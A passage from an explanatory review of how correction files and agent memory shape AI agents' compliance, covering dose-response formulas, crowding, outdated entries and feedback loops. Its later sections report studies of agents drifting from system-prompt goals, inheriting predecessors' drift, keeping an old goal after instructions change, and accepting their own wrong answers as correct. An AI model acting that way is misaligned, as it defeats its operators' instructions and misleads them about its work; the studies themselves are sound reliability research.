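Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, report a wider gap between records and rules. They wrote 71 scenarios for an agent working in financial analysis or customer support. In a typical scenario, someone corrects the agent's work on one company, and the researchers test whether it applies the lesson to another. Average compliance was 10% without any memory, 55% when the agent received raw records retrieved from past sessions, and 95% when a system turned the corrections into short directives and delivered each at the step where it applied. The directives took about 159 tokens per query, compared with 1,705 for the raw records.

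Vahdat and Vaezipoor built the system, the benchmark and the scoring criteria themselves. They also changed several things between the 55% version and the 95% version, including how the system stored and searched for corrections, resolved conflicts between them and timed their delivery. They acknowledge that their results can't separate the effects of these changes, but the breakdown by scenario type helps narrow down the cause. In the nine scenarios that tested simple recall of a correction, the agent already scored 89% with raw records, compared with 100% with directives. More than half of the 40-point gain came from two other groups of scenarios. In one, the agent had to apply corrections buried in long or numerous conversations, and in the other, the lesson came mostly from the agent's own failed tool calls. Better wording alone wouldn't have helped where the agent never received the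 correction or nobody had made one.

They also tested 54 scenarios in which retrieval mattered less, because the original conversation, with all the corrections, stayed in the agent's context. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with the directives added. Some of this gap again came from lessons that no person had stated, but the result fits the idea that an agent follows a directive more reliably than it infers the same lesson from a transcript.

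The overall 55% is another average over cases with very different results. With raw records, about 60 of the 71 scenarios averaged either 0 or 100% over five runs. The scoring exaggerates this split because a run scored zero if it broke certain fixed requirements, and five runs per scenario is a small sample.

### Wording an entry

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how one correction can become more usable. It starts as a complaint: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Stored as a memory, it says that the user prefers debug files to be cleaned up, which reads like a fact about the user. As a rule, it is an instruction to remove temporary and debug files created during the task before stopping. The most explicit version adds that the rule applies whenever a task may create files, and that the final state of the workspace determines whether the agent has followed it.

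The evidence favours writing an entry in one of the last two ways, stating the action, when to take it and a result that someone could check. Even if checkable wording doesn't make the agent more likely to comply at first, it lets a script or a second model catch the failures. If an agent still breaks a clear rule, the evidence better supports adding a check than adding more copies of the rule.

Including the history or the reason has less support. When Vahdat and Vaezipoor added a one-sentence justification to each rule, compliance stayed the same or fell slightly on every model they tested. They suggest that a model given a reason may weigh it and decide to override the rule. This result comes from one system in which most of the bare rules already worked, so there was little room for improvement. A reason might still help an agent with a case that the rule's wording doesn't cover. It therefore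 seems sensible to put the instruction first and keep any background short, or move the background to a file that the agent doesn't load.

The case against quoting the mistake is weaker than it looks. On Gemini, labelling harmful answers as negative examples was enough to stop them from spreading, and the damage in the corrective experiments probably depended on having the model's first answer in the prompt. The similar-looking Chinese characters discussed earlier are a reason for caution when the wrong form is easy to copy. An entry can leave out the wrong form unless the contrast matters, in which case clear labels and an explicit instruction should make the wrong form less likely to be taken as an example to follow.

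An example may still be worth adding when the behaviour is hard to describe, such as the tone of a reply or the layout of a report. Because directives and examples depend on partly different mechanisms, adding one good example to a directive might help more than adding a second directive, though nobody has tested this in a correction file. A simple test could compare the directive alone, the directive stated twice, and the directive with one example, using filler to keep the lengths equal.

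A dose series should therefore count each form of entry separately. Five entries about debug files could be one directive and four incident reports, and a sixth could have a very different effect depending on its form.

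## What happens as the file grows

A correction file can grow by one entry in three ways, which affect a behaviour differently. Suppose a file contains the entry "Run the tests before committing". Someone could add a second entry asking for tests, an unrelated entry about how to name image files, or an entry saying that the agent should now commit without running the tests because the server runs them.

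In the log-odds formula, b + γN^(1−α), N counts the entries that favour the target behaviour, so only the second request for tests counts as a dose. The entry about image files leaves N unchanged, so it can affect testing only by changing the weight of the existing entry. The entry about the server goes against testing. The agent needs to know the order of the two conflicting entries to tell which one is in force, but the formula has no term for order.

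### Unrelated rules

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. Each word counted as one instruction. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. The researchers tested each model five times at each length and used a program to check which words appeared. With 500 words on the list, the best model included only 68% of them. As the lists grew, the models' performance declined in three different ways.

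| Shape of the decline | Example | Share of the words included |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then a steeper fall |
| Linear | GPT-4.1 | A steady fall over the whole range |
| Exponential | Llama 4 Scout | A steep early fall, levelling off at a low share |

The "threshold" here is the point where the curve bends. Beyond it, the share of rules the model follows falls faster but still passes through intermediate values. This threshold describes how a model starts to stop following some rules in a long list, not how many entries it takes to establish one behaviour.

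These figures are out of date for the strongest models. In May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first re-ran three of the original models and got similar curves. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000.

| Model | Result on longer lists |
|---|---|
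| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Starts to miss words at about 750, and misses nearly half at 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Includes about half at 5,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Does very well up to 5,000, then often uses up its output on reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000 |

This is a company blog post, and some of the models had few runs (56 calls in total for DeepSeek), but those weaknesses can't explain such a large improvement. A more serious doubt is whether including words resembles following corrections. Every word on the list applies to the same report, and the model can satisfy each instruction by writing the word once. An entry in a correction file applies only at certain moments, which the agent has to recognise while doing another task. In the *TellOnce* tests, agents followed only about half of the 29 rules they had in view, and removing the irrelevant ones made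 no real difference, so the length of the list can't have been the main cause of those failures.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured load more precisely on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and each occurrence of the word counted as a separate trial. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, that limit fell to 18 or 19. How often rules apply therefore matters as well as how many there are, and fifty entries that rarely apply may burden an agent less than ten that apply constantly.

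Kutomanov also describes a test in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost none of any model's answers followed every rule. As with the 50-step sessions earlier, requiring perfection exaggerates the decline. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time and its lapses were independent, fewer than 2% of its answers would follow them all. For someone who cares about one entry, the relevant measure is how often the model follows that entry.

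It is less clear whether irrelevant entries do harm in files of ordinary size. Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026) report in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* that irrelevant rules taken from real context files reduced compliance. They also cite two studies of real configuration files, by McMillan and by Zhang and colleagues, that found no drop as the files grew, though only within small size ranges. These results are compatible if compliance stays level until files reach a certain size and then falls, or if some models and rules are more sensitive than others.

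### A ceiling on compliance

Liu, Yang and Zhao offer a simple formula for crowding:

compliance with entry i = θᵢ × g(A)

Here θᵢ is how often the agent follows the entry before any crowding, and A is the total load of the file. The function g starts at 1 for an empty file and stays level or falls as the load grows. If θᵢ is 90% and g has fallen to 0.8, the agent follows the entry 72% of the time.

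In this formula, crowding limits compliance. If g has fallen to 0.45, the agent will follow even a perfect entry only 45% of the time, so no wording can bring the behaviour to its crossover point. More copies would only add to the load. This limit is an assumption, and nobody has shown that crowding works this way in an agent. Crowding could instead lower the log-odds by a fixed amount, and stronger entries could then make up for it.

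The model also assumes that adding an instruction never makes the agent more likely to follow another one. This is reasonable for unrelated entries, such as a rule about image files and a rule about tests, so the crowding formula suits them. The log-odds formula suits repeated entries, such as several about tests, because it allows them to reinforce each other.

### New entries that replace old ones

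When a project changes its conventions, the old entry often stays in the file. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) studies a simple version of this problem. In its basic task, a text assigns a value to a variable, then changes it several times, with unrelated lines in between. The model has to give the current value. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave an old value, over 300 texts for each column.

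| Old values in the text | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that gave an old value | 18% | 38% | 55% |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

In 331 of its 333 errors, the model gave an old value of the right variable. It made almost no errors on equally long texts in which the variable never changed, so length alone didn't cause the errors. But with eight old values, accuracy fell from 51% in texts of 20 lines to 38% in texts of 80.

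The decline is gradual, and a simple calculation comes close to it. Guo and colleagues analyse a one-layer model in which the current value and the old ones compete for attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next output. If k old values are equally attractive and the current one is c times as attractive as any of them, then:

odds of giving the current value = c / k

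Each doubling of k should lower the log-odds by 0.69, and the two doublings in the table lowered them by about 1.0 and 0.7. Solving for c gives values between 6 and 9, so the newest assignment counted for roughly as much as six to nine old ones. Recency therefore helped a lot, but enough old values could still outweigh the current one. The old values didn't count equally, since the model's wrong answers favoured the most recent of them. Wang and Sun, whose work Kutomanov summarises, likewise found that in every model they tested, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates.

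Stronger models tolerate more updates. With 64 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 7 of 50 texts. In another version of the task, with 256 old values, it gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still often failed on a much harder task, following 2,048 transfers between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right final contents in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Opus's failures came from reaching its output limit. That task is more like working out a warehouse's stock from its log than reading two conflicting corrections.

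A correction file will rarely contain 64 versions of one rule, so the results for a single old value are more useful. In one set of dialogues, the user changed a preference once, then brought up the old choice again in ambiguous terms near the end ("I am still thinking about" it). Qwen2.5-7B gave the current preference in 27 of 120 cases. It did so in 96 cases when a statement that the old choice was no longer current replaced the ambiguous mention. The same change raised GPT-4o's correct answers from 97 to 117.

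Position still mattered for Qwen2.5-7B when the wording was clear. The researchers took 600 dialogues that each contained a statement marking an old preference as obsolete, and moved that statement closer to the question without changing any of the messages. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it in either position.

In all of these tasks, a model looks up a value, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often working agents fail. The evidence still favours deleting or rewriting an outdated entry over adding a second one that overrides it. A note such as "we used to use tabs, but now we use spaces" keeps the old convention in the context.

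### Exceptions that spread

An exception contradicts an earlier entry in only some of the cases that the earlier entry covers. For example, one entry might require the agent to format every source file, and a later entry might exclude generated files. The exception may also make the agent less likely to format ordinary files.

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, July 2026) reported this kind of side effect in a task with numbers. The examples first labelled even numbers "positive", multiples of 3 "negative" and multiples of 5 "positive". No number belonged to more than one of these groups, and the examples left out multiples of 4. Most models extended the rule for even numbers to multiples of 4. The researchers then added up to eight examples that labelled multiples of 4 "negative", while the right answers for all other numbers stayed the same.

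As the number of these examples rose, the models became more accurate on multiples of 4 and less accurate on other even numbers. Accuracy also fell on multiples of 5, but by less. This smaller fall suggests that the models drifted towards answering "negative" in general, and the larger fall on other even numbers suggests that they also applied the exception to the rest of the group it came from. Keeping the examples in their original order, with the exceptions last, gave higher average accuracy than shuffling them.

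Park and Choi suggest that a model handles similar cases with the same internal computation, so a change meant for some of them affects the rest. They say their results are consistent with this idea, but they don't identify the computation. A simpler explanation is that the model copies labels from numbers that look similar. Multiples of 4 and other even numbers both end in an even digit, so copying would produce the same mistakes.

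The model in this experiment had to infer the exception from examples, but an entry in a correction file can state its scope: "Don't format files in the generated folder. Format all other source files as usual." It is easy to test whether stating the scope prevents the side effect. A dose series for an exception should include tasks that the exception covers, tasks that only the original rule covers, and tasks that involve neither.

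### What tests on real repositories measure

Correction files may grow more than their editing histories suggest. Liu, Yang and Zhao cite Chakrabarti's study of 1,867 code projects, in which context files more than doubled in size over their lifetime and deletions became rarer as the files aged. This pattern makes a file more likely to become crowded and to retain contradictory instructions.

A longer file also costs more money, because the agent sends it to the model with every call during a session. Liu, Yang and Zhao report that Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that context files can raise the cost of running a model by a fifth or more without a matching gain in task success.

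That finding is a good reason to keep these files short, but it doesn't show that agents ignore them. Task success means that the agent solved the problem it was given, such as fixing a bug. An agent can fix the bug without adding a line to the changelog, or the reverse. An entry about the changelog could therefore raise compliance from 10% to 90% without changing the rate of fixed bugs, so a test of task success can't locate the crossover point for a particular entry.

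### Telling a weak file from a crowded one

When a model often fails to follow an entry, the file may be prompting the behaviour too weakly, or other entries may be interfering. A clearer or additional entry addresses the first problem, while the second requires fewer entries. To tell which problem it is, one can remove the unrelated entries and measure compliance again with the same tasks, model and settings.

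Suppose an agent runs the tests in 8 of 20 sessions when it has the full file. These are some possible results when the file contains only the entries about tests.

| Sessions with the behaviour, after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | The file was too crowded |
| 9 of 20 | The entries about tests are too weak |
| 12 of 20 | Unclear without more sessions |

The 95% interval is 22% to 61% for 8 out of 20 and 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20. These don't overlap, so the first result would be fairly clear. The second result wouldn't rule out a small effect of crowding, but it would show that deleting entries can't fully solve the problem.

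Removing entries also shortens the file, so a third version should replace them with neutral text, as in a dose series. If compliance is high with the short file and low with the neutral text, length is the problem. If compliance is high with both, the removed rules were competing with the target entry. Older entries that contradict the target entry are related to it, so they should stay in for this comparison and be removed in a separate one. Otherwise, the effect of a leftover contradiction could be mistaken for crowding.

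If the file does turn out to be crowded, deleting the entries that the agent most often ignores may remove the wrong ones. Liu, Yang and Zhao prove within their model that this can happen, because compliance records don't show how much an entry helps when the agent follows it. A rule against deleting the production database may be hard to follow consistently and still be worth more than ten rules about file names. Entries that are outdated, that duplicate something a script already checks, or that apply to work the agent no longer does are safer to delete first.

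## When an agent's own actions feed the file

The previous sections treated the file as something people write, but many agents also read records of their own actions. During a session, the commands an agent has run stay in its context until the software trims them. Across sessions, it may keep notes in a store such as Claude Code's auto memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a feedback loop because the agent's decisions determine what enters its memory, which then shapes later decisions.

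Suppose an agent commits code without running the tests. Its context now contains a demonstration of skipping them, which may make it slightly more likely to skip them at the next commit. If it does, the context then contains two such demonstrations. The same loop can strengthen a good habit.

### How a smooth response can produce two stable states

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the share of an agent's recent records that show the target behaviour. The agent then produces a new batch of records, which replaces the old one:

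next p = sigmoid(−4 + 8p)

If none of the recent records show the behaviour, its log-odds are −4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 2%. If all of them do, its log-odds are +4, a probability of about 98%. The response is smooth, since each 10-percentage-point increase in p, the share of recent records showing the behaviour, adds 0.8 to the log-odds. In a weaker loop, sigmoid(−1.5 + 3p), the same increase adds only 0.3.

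| Batch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong loop, starting at 45% | 45% | 40% | 31% | 18% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Strong loop, starting at 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Weak loop, starting at 45% | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Weak loop, starting at 55% | 55% | 54% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 51% | 51% |

The strong loop has two stable states, at about 2% and 98%, and the starting share determines which one it reaches. The weak loop settles at 50% whether it starts above or below that level.

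Both loops leave a share of exactly 50% unchanged, so the outcome depends on what happens to a small departure from it. The slope of the curve at 50% is a quarter of the number that multiplies p, so it is 2 in the strong loop and 0.75 in the weak one. A departure of 5 points therefore grows to about 10 points in the next batch of the strong loop, but shrinks to less than 4 in the weak one. When the slope is above 1, departures keep growing until the curve flattens near the top or bottom. If a loop isn't symmetrical, the share that reproduces itself may not be 50%, but the slope at that share must still be above 1 for the loop to have two stable states.

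A correction can switch such a system from one state to the other. Suppose the strong loop has settled at 2% when someone adds an entry with a strength of 1.5 log-odds, the same as in the earlier steep-rise example.

| Batches since someone added the entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share showing the behaviour | 2% | 9% | 14% | 20% | 30% | 47% | 78% | 98% |

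If the user deletes the entry after the fifth batch, the share falls back to 2%, but if they delete it after the sixth, it climbs to 98% and stays there. This happens even though the file is the same as it was at the start, because the agent's own records now sustain the behaviour. To restore the old behaviour, the user would have to clear enough of those records to bring the share below 50%, or add an opposing entry that lowers the log-odds by more than about 1.1 and keep it until the records have changed.

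This loop also has a real threshold in the strength of the entry. An entry with a strength of 1.0 would raise the share from 2% to only about 10%, while one with a strength of 1.1 would eventually raise it to 99%. A test that ran only one batch after adding each entry would find almost no difference between them. With real agents, the threshold would be less exact because batches are small, and an unlucky run of records could set off the larger rise without any new entry.

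### One measured loop

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, applied a similar model to a working agent. The agent answered questions by writing database queries, graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and stored them for use on similar questions. Such an agent can accept a wrong answer, rely on it later and repeat the mistake. In a separate test on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

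In their model, p is the share of trusted records that are wrong, and the agent's error rate is e₀ + κp, where e₀ is the rate with no wrong records. They estimate κ at about 0.38, so going from no wrong records to only wrong ones would add about 38 percentage points to the error rate. They prove that this feedback leaves more wrong records in the memory than lenient grading alone would, and they derive the same condition for stability, a slope below 1.

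At this agent's 54.0% accuracy, their formula gives a slope of at most about 0.38, however lenient the grader is. The measured loop is therefore much too weak for a runaway, which remains a theoretical possibility in their work. The memory still helped overall, since the same agent scored 52.4% without it.

A coding agent's habits could produce stronger feedback than wrong answers to database questions, because every commit involves the same choice about whether to run the tests. Database questions differ from one another, so a wrong answer to one may have little influence on the next.

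### Movement and lasting change

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to change the course of a loop in which software feeds a model's output back into its input. Each run lasted 30 steps, and most of the experiments used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens in loops that kept only the most recent text, and up to 3,000 in loops that kept everything. Kaplanski then grouped the runs by how similar their text was, and compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one from the same prompt.

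With about 40 inserted tokens, half of the disturbed runs ended in a different group from their undisturbed partners. But two undisturbed runs from the same prompt also ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because the model samples its output at random, so the 40 tokens added only about 15 percentage points. With longer insertions, the share of different endings levelled off near 67%, at most about 32 points above the rate for undisturbed runs.

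Kaplanski also counted the runs that left their original group at the insertion and were outside it at the end, because a different ending alone doesn't show that the inserted text caused a lasting change. A run may move as soon as the text appears and then return, or it may be unaffected by the text and drift elsewhere later by chance. A stricter measure counted only the runs that ended in the group they had first moved to.

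| Lasting change | Loop that keeps the last 12,000 characters | Loop that keeps the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the original group at the end | At most about 36%, with 400 tokens | Above 50% from about 400 tokens, and 75–80% by 1,500 |
| In the group it first moved to | About 16% at all doses tested | About 50% with 1,500 tokens |

The software's rule for trimming the context made a large difference. In the loop with bounded memory, the inserted text dropped out within 10 to 15 steps, so this loop is the closer parallel to deleting an entry. Most of those runs showed no lasting departure. In the loop with full history, the text was still in the context at the end, so the higher figures there don't show that the change would have survived its removal.

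The variety of the inserted text mattered as well as its amount. In the full-history loop, long insertions that repeated the same material left 54% to 58% of runs outside their original group, compared with 74% to 79% for insertions of varied material. This is a reason to doubt that five copies of one entry would change a model's behaviour as much as five different entries.

These results come from a single-author preprint, and the only replication it reports used another small OpenAI model. The groups reflect how similar the texts are, so they can't show whether an agent would follow a rule. The stricter measure also depends on when the run ends. With 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, it was 51%, 32% and 41% after 30 steps, but 53%, 46% and 46% after 50 more steps.

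Tests of correction files also need to distinguish temporary changes in behaviour from lasting ones. If an agent follows a new entry in the next task but not in the tenth, a check after one task would count the entry as a success and a check after ten would count it as a failure. A dose series can record both results, and its zero-dose runs show how much the agent's behaviour varies without the entry.

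### Agents that continue their own record

Feedback can also make an agent drift away from its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated trading job. The system prompt told the agent to reduce the carbon emissions of a fund's investments, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then measured whether the agent returned to the emissions goal over the next 10 steps. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of the simulation.

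The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens. Longer phases generally led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right investments afterwards. Sonnet's only notable failure was to keep many of its old holdings after 64 steps, when messages in the simulation also urged it to favour profit.

A longer profit phase changes several things at once, so the researchers tested them separately. When they replaced the phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the agent's investments but emptied its context, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. The visible record of earlier actions was therefore the main cause. The researchers suggest that the agents were copying their past behaviour. In another test, they filled the record with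 examples of nonsense replies, and the agents became worse at returning to the goal as the examples accumulated. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of messages urging them to abandon their goal. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where agents set the order of the queue in an emergency room. Most models recovered, and only Qwen3-235B had notable drift left after inheriting a record of an agent under pressure.

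When someone replaces the model behind an agent, the new model may behave well in a fresh session but pick up its predecessor's habits from saved notes or an unfinished session. A test with an empty memory would miss this.

### When an agent rewrites its own notes

An agent can also damage its notes by summarising them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied memory consolidation, in which a model repeatedly condenses records of past tasks into general lessons. In the clearest test, they took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. By the tenth pass, it could solve only 10 of the 19 with the notes in view.

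The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles GPT-5.4 failed, but the results section gives it as the share the model still solved. The chart shows 52.6% solved, or 10 of 19, so about 47% failed. When the model instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle, so the drop is unlikely to have come from selecting puzzles the model had solved by luck.

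The researchers also ran a larger test ten times, using 33 puzzles the model had solved at least once without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The comparison between one pass and ten is more reliable than the comparisons with no memory, because choosing puzzles the model had already solved may have inflated the no-memory figure.

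Another experiment compared different ways of updating the notes.

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but didn't edit any | 64.0% |
| Added notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The 20-point gap between the two versions that only added notes directly measures feedback, because they differed only in whether the model could see its old notes while writing new ones. Errors in the old notes evidently carried over into the new ones.

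The problem also affected coding agents that could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, reached 80% with it, and had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then to 48%, which was still above its score without memory. Filling the context with about 790,000 tokens of padding changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so a longer context alone doesn't explain the decline.

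The tests were mostly puzzles and simulated tasks, and the notes contained problem-solving lessons rather than user corrections. The results still favour keeping each original correction and letting the agent propose changes instead of rewriting the file after every session. Deleting an outdated entry seems safer than merging it with others, since the version that allowed deletion but not editing did better than the one that rewrote notes.

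When an agent fails with its memory loaded, the memory isn't always the cause. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model traced 52% of them to a note the agent had followed. The most common problem was a wrong note (70 cases), and in another 41 cases the agent applied a valid note outside its scope. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171. Some of those may be ordinary variation between runs, like the differences between Kaplanski's undisturbed loops.

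### Has anyone found two stable states?

No published work appears to demonstrate two stable states in a deployed agent with a correction file. A few experiments show that an agent's history can still affect its behaviour after its instructions change, but demonstrating two stable states would take more than that.

The closest evidence is a goal-reversal test by Menon and colleagues. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. Sonnet with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Agents almost always followed one goal completely. This pattern is consistent with two stable states, but the second phase lasted only 10 steps. Messages during that phase also pushed the agent back towards profit, so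 its history alone may not have been enough to sustain the old behaviour.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tried something closer to deleting an entry. Tallam edited an agent's self-description to instruct it to be decisive and avoid caveats, and the agent then stored memories of users who preferred fast, confident answers. Tallam later restored the original description but left the memories in place. The agent's decisiveness, as scored by another model, had risen from 2.0 to 7.0 and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

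This lasting effect doesn't require two stable states. The stored memories still favoured quick and confident answers, so we would expect them to have a lasting effect through ordinary in-context learning. The test is also very small, with five tasks and one model family. A follow-up used two other models and memories about unrelated technical questions, but Tallam acknowledges that it can't separate a lasting effect of the old description from the effect of adding any text to the context.

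*CrystalMem* (2026) uses the word "hysteresis", the usual term for the dependence of a system's present state on its past. Its test cuts an agent's memory to a quarter of its size, then restores the space and measures how much ability is still missing. Lost information could explain such a deficit, since restoring the space doesn't bring back deleted notes. The test is still a useful model for testing correction files, because it measures the agent both when memory is cut and when it is restored.

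A direct test would start two copies of an agent with the same model and correction file but different records, only one set of which shows the target behaviour. Both copies would work through many sessions, adding their own records. Their behaviour should converge if the feedback loop has one stable state, but if it has two, the copies should keep behaving differently even after the original records have dropped out of the context. A third copy, which keeps its starting records and can't add new ones, would show how much of the difference comes from feedback.

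An easier check is to give the agent prepared records in which the behaviour appears 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and measure how often it shows the behaviour next. In the strong loop above, an agent given a 25% record shows the behaviour 12% of the time, and one given a 75% record shows it 88% of the time, so the agent moves further from the middle. In the weak loop, the same records lead to rates of 32% and 68%, which are closer to the middle. If a real agent's results resemble those of the weak loop, its user can expect the behaviour to change back after they delete the entry, though the old records may take several sessions to drop out.

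## How to forecast the change for a given file

To forecast a crossover, a file's maintainer measures the behaviour at a few low doses, fits a curve to the results and finds the dose at which the curve reaches 50%. They then write down the prediction and test it at higher doses not used in the fit. This test is the most important step, because curves that agree closely at low doses can differ widely at higher ones. The maintainer can add the extra entries to a test copy instead of waiting for the real file to grow.

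### Three curves through the same readings

Suppose a dose series gives log-odds of −4 at 4 entries, −3 at 9 and −2 at 16. The log-odds formula, b + γN^(1−α), has three unknowns, so three exact readings determine them. Here the log-odds rise by 1 whenever √N rises by 1, so α = 0.5, γ = 1 and b = −6, as in the earlier example with a crossover at 36 entries.

Without the measurement at 9 entries, the prediction depends on how evidence adds up. Going from 4 to 16 entries raised the log-odds by 2, and they need to rise by another 2. If evidence adds up linearly, that will take another 12 entries, for a total of 28. If it grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, each quadrupling adds 2, so the file will need 64 entries.

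| Evidence grows with | Crossover | Probability at 9 entries | At 25 | At 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of entries | 28 | 4.0% | 38% | 79% |
| Its square root | 36 | 4.7% | 27% | 50% |
| Its logarithm | 64 | 5.6% | 20% | 30% |

At 9 entries, neighbouring curves differ by less than one percentage point. Reducing the standard error to 0.4 points at that dose would take about 2,800 sessions, and the readings at 4 and 16 entries also have errors. At 36 entries, the three curves predict about 32, 20 and 12 occurrences in 40 sessions, so a small test at that dose would distinguish them much better. Until someone runs that test, the forecast has to be a range, from 28 to 64.

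### Sampling gives poor warning

At 4 entries, the behaviour in this example has a probability of 1.8%. It would occur five times in about 280 sessions on average, and a check of 20 sessions would miss it about 70% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a probability is far below 1 in n, the average of n samples is almost always 0, whether the behaviour is rare or practically impossible.

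Five occurrences in 280 sessions still leave a 95% interval of 0.8% to 4.1%, or −4.9 to −3.1 in log-odds. Even if the measurement at 16 entries were exact and we knew that evidence grows with the square root of the number of entries, this uncertainty would put the crossover anywhere from 29 to 56 entries.

The standard error of measured log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)), where n is the number of sessions and p is the proportion in which the behaviour occurs. With 100 sessions, it's about 0.75 when the behaviour occurs 1.8% of the time, 0.31 at 12% and 0.20 at 50%. If the interface doesn't report usable probabilities, most sessions should therefore use doses at which the behaviour already appears fairly often.

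An average over tasks can also hide an early warning. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many outputs for each query and calls the share that show a behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how those probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. A maintainer wants to forecast the effect of more entries, not more queries, but can still rank the test tasks by how often they show the behaviour. The tasks with the highest rates at low doses will probably cross the threshold first, so the ranking is especially useful when the behaviour is an unwanted side effect.

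### Adding a floor and a ceiling

The basic formula assumes that the behaviour eventually becomes almost certain. Kowalyshyn and colleagues, in their study of the grid and the ring, used a version without this assumption:

p = p₀ + (q − p₀) × sigmoid(b + γN^(1−α))

Here p₀ is the floor, the rate before the examples have any effect, and q is the ceiling, the rate the curve approaches. They estimated the floor directly from contexts of up to 100 tokens and fitted the other four numbers by minimising the squared error. They ran the search from 16 random starting points and kept the best result, since a single search can settle on a poor fit.

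For a correction file, the floor comes from the sessions at dose zero. The other numbers are better fitted by maximum likelihood than by least squares, because the difference between 0.2% and 2% barely changes the squared error. If the behaviour occurs in k of n sessions at a given dose, and its predicted probability there is p, this means maximising the sum of k·ln(p) + (n − k)·ln(1 − p) over all doses.

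In this version, (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) gives the dose at which the probability is halfway between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 60%, that is 35%. To find where the behaviour itself reaches 50%, solve

b + γN^(1−α) = ln((0.5 − p₀)/(q − 0.5))

which has no solution if the ceiling is 50% or lower.

Early readings may not reveal a low ceiling. The two curves below both have a floor of 0 and match the three readings from the example, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 55%.

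| Entries | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 27% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Ceiling of 55% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 25% | 40% | 53% | 55% |

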